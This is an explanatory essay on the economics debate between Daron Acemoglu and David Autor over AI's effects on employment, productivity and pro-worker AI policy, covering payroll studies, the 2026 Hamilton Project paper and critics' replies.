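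Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study, with data to September 2025, gave a widely quoted figure of 16%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it adjusted for events at individual firms. On the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months.

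Employment of young people has fallen mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Departures have increased little, and base pay shows no clear change. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace their own work. Where they use it mainly to complement their work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern is close to what Acemoglu's theory predicts. It fits Autor's view less well, because novices gained most from AI in many experiments, yet employers in exposed occupations are hiring fewer of them. It also complicates Acemoglu's account of the industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both kinds of use from conversations with the same AI model, Claude, so how firms and workers use a model may matter as much as what its developers intended.

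The three economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they take account of education, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. AI is probably part of the explanation, but the study cannot establish how large a part.

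National figures for late 2026 show no mass displacement either. HRD America reported in December that unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number in a country with around 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above trend, but these may not last once the building slows.

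Productivity is harder to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range over the past two years and close to the average since 1947, so it does not suggest a boom. But it cannot confirm Acemoglu's forecast either, because a gain of 0.07% a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Only a large and lasting acceleration would clearly prove him wrong.

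Labour's share of income has fallen, as Acemoglu predicted. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been falling long before generative AI, and his calculation implies that AI would have only a small effect on it.

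### Objections and replies

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, expects much larger productivity gains from AI than Acemoglu does. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Firms first spend heavily on retraining people and reorganising work, and official statistics include this spending but leave out most of the know-how it creates. Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains had begun to appear, citing US productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade.

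Acemoglu accepts that firms have to reorganise, and argues that the gains will therefore take longer than a decade. He also says several studies have found little improvement in productivity at most companies that adopted AI. The slower growth reported in November supports his view for now. But their disagreement is largely about timing, and most of the ten years covered by the 2024 forecast are still to come.

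The Economist attacked Acemoglu's work in August 2026, and the dispute that followed was partly about the magazine's motives. In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), the former Spanish minister Alberto Garzón attributes the attack to Acemoglu's challenge to the power of large technology companies, though he finds Acemoglu's proposals too vague. Knuchel (2026), in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*, thinks the likely cause was Acemoglu's views on AI and liberalism. Neither explanation shows whether his forecast is right. In his essay, Acemoglu rejects both the excitement about AI and the fear of it, and he complained to Fortune that August of "a tendency to escalate everything" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

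The economics writer Noah Smith questions whether anyone can choose a direction for AI. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, he recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years. Instead, hiring and salaries in radiology rose. Smith asks how inventors could design AI to complement radiologists and not replace them if someone with Hinton's knowledge could not tell which it would do.

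Acemoglu cites radiologists too, as evidence that AI displaces people slowly. His essay offers a partial answer to Smith with its example of a tool that predicts where pupils will have difficulty and leaves the teaching to the teacher. The tool's designers can know whom they want to help but not how a school will use it, and a school short of money might give each teacher more pupils.

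## What do the two propose together, and where do they still differ?

Acemoglu and Autor took a joint position before either published the 2024 work described above. In *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) argued that companies were steering generative AI towards automation and the surveillance of workers. They saw a better course, in which AI could create new tasks and help teachers, nurses, electricians and plumbers do more expert work, reducing inequality "by leveling workers up". For example, an electrician who met a rare fault could use AI to get the missing knowledge on the spot.

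The three economists rejected the popular idea that AI would narrow inequality by displacing well-paid accountants and financial analysts. They argued that these people would then compete for lower-paid jobs and push down pay there too. Acemoglu repeated the point in a Kent Clark Center survey of prominent economists.

The memo made five proposals. The US government should tax employing people at the same rate as buying equipment or software, limit workplace surveillance, and fund research on AI that complements workers. It should also build up its own AI expertise and use that expertise to advise publicly funded schools and hospitals on which tools are good enough to adopt.

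### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) returned to the subject in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a longer paper for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They call this a demanding definition because many useful technologies don't meet it.

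They illustrate it with aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024, and three imaginary AI tools. One tool uses a hard-hat camera to give instructions so exact that "any kid with a screwdriver" could maintain a plane. Airlines would stop paying for expertise they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Another tool suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic. It lets mechanics solve rarer problems, but it also lets novices compete for work that used to go to veterans. The last tool helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so mechanics who move into it don't take anyone's job.

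The paper sorts technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from an electrician's work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at their current tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
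| Automation | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls | No |
| New task-creating | Computer networks and fibre optics, which need expert installers | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do others' expert tasks | Pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |

A better tool can hurt the people who use it if demand grows too little, as with the insurance clerks described earlier. New tasks avoid this problem because they add work that needs people, but they don't always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the work was quick to learn and paid little.

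In 2024, Autor based his hope largely on levelling technologies, which the joint paper rates as ambiguous. Before the pulse oximeter, one person drew blood, another analysed it and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can get the reading without help. This makes the technician more valuable, but the others may lose out unless they can move on to harder cases.

The rating is more cautious than the 2023 memo but not a retraction of it. Under it, a doctor's loss counts as much as a technician's gain, though someone who mainly wants to restore middle-class jobs could reasonably give the gain more weight. Cheaper expert services were also part of Autor's plan from the start.

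Middle-class workers face a greater risk if a tool removes the need for expertise altogether, as ride-hailing apps did for taxi drivers. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of drivers in the United States rose sharply, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that the apps benefited many people by opening up an occupation they preferred to their alternatives, but don't count the apps as pro-worker.

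### The case for intervention

The three economists think that companies invest too little in pro-worker AI, though they admit that their evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist. Many of their reasons, such as the industry's concentration and its pursuit of artificial general intelligence, also appear in Acemoglu's own account. They add that workers' bargaining power can give firms a reason to automate even when output falls. Suppose a team's rare knowledge lets its members earn $300,000 a year more in total than they could elsewhere. If the firm replaces them with software and loses $100,000 of output, its shareholders are still $200,000 better off, although the economy produces less. The three cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that firms do target automation at work that pays such premiums.

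They also argue that AI suits collaboration better than automation, because a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while one that works alone has to be almost flawless. Software development has since come to fit this argument poorly. Coding agents make mistakes, but companies let them do much of the work because people and automatic tests can check the results.

The paper sets out nine policy directions:

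1. **Health care and education.** The government already pays for much of both. Public insurance covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Public insurers could, for example, set payment rules for nurse practitioners who use AI.
2. **Expertise in government.** Officials need AI specialists to set goals and judge products.
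3. **Research grants.** Federal agencies could fund research on how AI can support people's decisions and learning. They invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024.
4. **Competitions.** Prizes like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would let rival ideas compete for public money.
5. **Tax.** The government could tax labour and software equally.
6. **Antitrust.** Start-ups tend to build what dominant firms will buy, so stricter enforcement could make room for other business models.
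7. **Worker voice.** Workers could help decide how employers use AI, and safety rules could limit surveillance. One call-centre company in Colombia used AI to watch employees through cameras in their homes and send managers screenshots of people eating at their desks.
8. **Ownership of expertise.** Employers can train AI on their best workers' performance and then replace them. New laws could give workers and artists more control over such use.
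9. **Licensing.** Looser rules would let nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work and paralegals more of lawyers' work.

The five proposals of 2023 did not include antitrust, ownership of expertise or licensing. Looser licensing would mainly help levelling technologies spread, so the three economists evidently want more of these technologies despite their ambiguous rating.

### Objections from Gans and the American Enterprise Institute

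Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. A tool that expands workers' capabilities can also make their expertise less scarce and therefore less valuable. He compares this with education. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, and mass schooling removed their advantage. By the paper's logic, schooling would be a levelling technology with mixed effects on workers, yet Gans thinks everyone, including its authors, would agree that education is pro-worker.

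The paradox is less severe than it looks, because growing demand can keep pay high, as it has for nurse practitioners. Data science barely existed as an occupation 20 years ago, but in 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. But if mass schooling would be rated only "ambiguous", the rating does little to help a government decide what to fund.

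Gans also argues that a technology's effects are hard to predict, and the paper's examples support him. The three economists and others are developing the teaching tool that Acemoglu described in his July essay. They are working with small companies and nonprofits, and plan to test the tool in India first. They think it might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans replies that it might instead enable more people to teach effectively, which would make it a levelling tool.

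Another example is a chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built for couriers with hearing impairments, who could not easily phone customers. It closed the gap between their reviews and those of other couriers. The paper counts it as pro-worker because it made the couriers' other skills more useful, but it created no new task.

The paper also compares an AI assistant for cleaners with the app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. Its authors guess that the two use much the same technology but are intended for different purposes, the assistant to support workers and the app to control them. They can't tell whether employers will eventually use the assistant to control cleaners too.

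The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that governments can steer technology at all. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points to inventions whose effects on jobs surprised people. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. AEI argues that planners lack the knowledge to foresee such effects, and that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have not identified what the market is getting wrong. It prefers training, competition and stronger safety nets, and expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually.

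"Eventually" can mean decades, as it did for British textile workers. The joint paper also identifies at least two market failures: unequal taxes, and firms that profit from replacing well-paid workers even when output falls. The doubt about planners' knowledge is harder to answer. The paper's best evidence that governments can influence technology is the spread of electronic health records. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of US hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This shows that a government can speed up adoption of a technology it has already chosen, but not that it can predict which AI tools will create new tasks.

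At the paper's launch on February 25, Johnson rejected the view that nobody can or should change the direction of technology. Acemoglu said that government could not do it alone, as The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) reports. In an October debate reprinted in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he argued that if AI is going to transform jobs and much else, democratic institutions should decide its direction. His argument gives governments a reason to try, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

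### Where Acemoglu and Autor differ

They disagree most clearly about what will happen if nobody intervenes. At the February launch, Acemoglu said AI could create many new tasks, but "this is not the direction that AI is going". He had similarly written in a 2023 survey published by Chicago Booth that generative AI could be useful to workers without a college education, but that he did not see the current path leading to this.

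The Wall Street Journal questioned 16 economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, in June 2026, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). Bharat Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* reports that five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a net gain. Acemoglu was among the five who expected a net loss, but Autor was not. Those five also thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them.

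Autor is more hopeful but makes few firm predictions. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* reports that he told another Wall Street Journal panel that month that he did not foresee a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". In a discussion summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Autor said the evidence that AI had already destroyed jobs was inconclusive, since tariffs and interest rates might also explain weak hiring. He still expected AI to change hiring and skill requirements across much of the economy.

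They also seem to differ on how much steering AI needs. At the launch, Autor spoke of "huge upside" and "huge risk", and wanted to steer AI "modestly" in a socially beneficial direction. Acemoglu had the more ambitious aim of changing the priorities of researchers within the industry. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Autor and Johnson also urged policymakers to use "all levers available", and Autor put his name to all nine policy directions.

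On levelling and new tasks, Acemoglu and Autor differ mostly in emphasis. Autor's 2024 essay is mainly about giving more people access to expert work that already exists. Acemoglu puts new tasks first, as he did in *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI. In their joint paper, the two adopt Acemoglu's view that technology that creates new tasks is the safest for workers. But Autor's research on job titles supplied much of the evidence for the value of new tasks, and Acemoglu has endorsed the wider use of nurse practitioners. The choice between levelling and new tasks matters most to workers who can't easily move into new occupations. Levelling could help them sooner, while new tasks have recently gone mostly to people with more education.

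They also worry about different dangers. Autor worries most that expertise will lose its value, while Acemoglu worries more about displacement and the power of a few companies. Acemoglu writes, in an article that Gans quotes in their exchange, that the interests of AI leaders are "rather different from those of American workers". AI that made most expertise worthless would probably bring both dangers.

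Because of these concerns, Autor's essay focuses more on training and the rules on who may do expert work, while Acemoglu writes more about taxes, competition and the aims of AI developers. Each set of remedies depends partly on the other. Training does little for workers if companies build only tools that replace them, and licensing rules that stop nurses from using better tools would remove most of the benefit.

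### The sceptic and the optimist

By late 2024, the press was presenting Acemoglu and Autor as opponents. Then a study appeared that seemed to challenge both their views. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, reported that a large American company had given 1,018 materials scientists access to an AI tool in random order. He reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

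If AI could speed up research this much, Acemoglu's forecast might be far too low, since he gave almost no weight to AI's contributions to science. But the tool had also widened the gap between stronger and weaker scientists, the opposite of what Autor hoped for. In The Wall Street Journal that December, Acemoglu called the study "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored".

In January 2025, a computer scientist raised doubts about the study with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. After a confidential review, the university announced in May that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. Acemoglu and Autor said the same in a statement. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then. The study is therefore not evidence for or against either man's view, though their praise for it suggests that both were willing to accept results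 that contradicted their expectations.

These labels are still in use. In July, Fortune (2026) called Acemoglu the field's "most rigorous skeptic" of claims about AI and productivity. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts commentators into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. She places Acemoglu among the patient, who expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually over decades. That description fits his view of the pace of change but not his expectation of a net loss of jobs.

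Autor appears with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among the "excited", who think AI will create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. An asterisk marks him as a "conditional optimist" because he considers large-scale job creation possible, while Andreessen and Tan consider it the most likely result if things continue as they are. His view of how likely it is is closer to Acemoglu's than to theirs.
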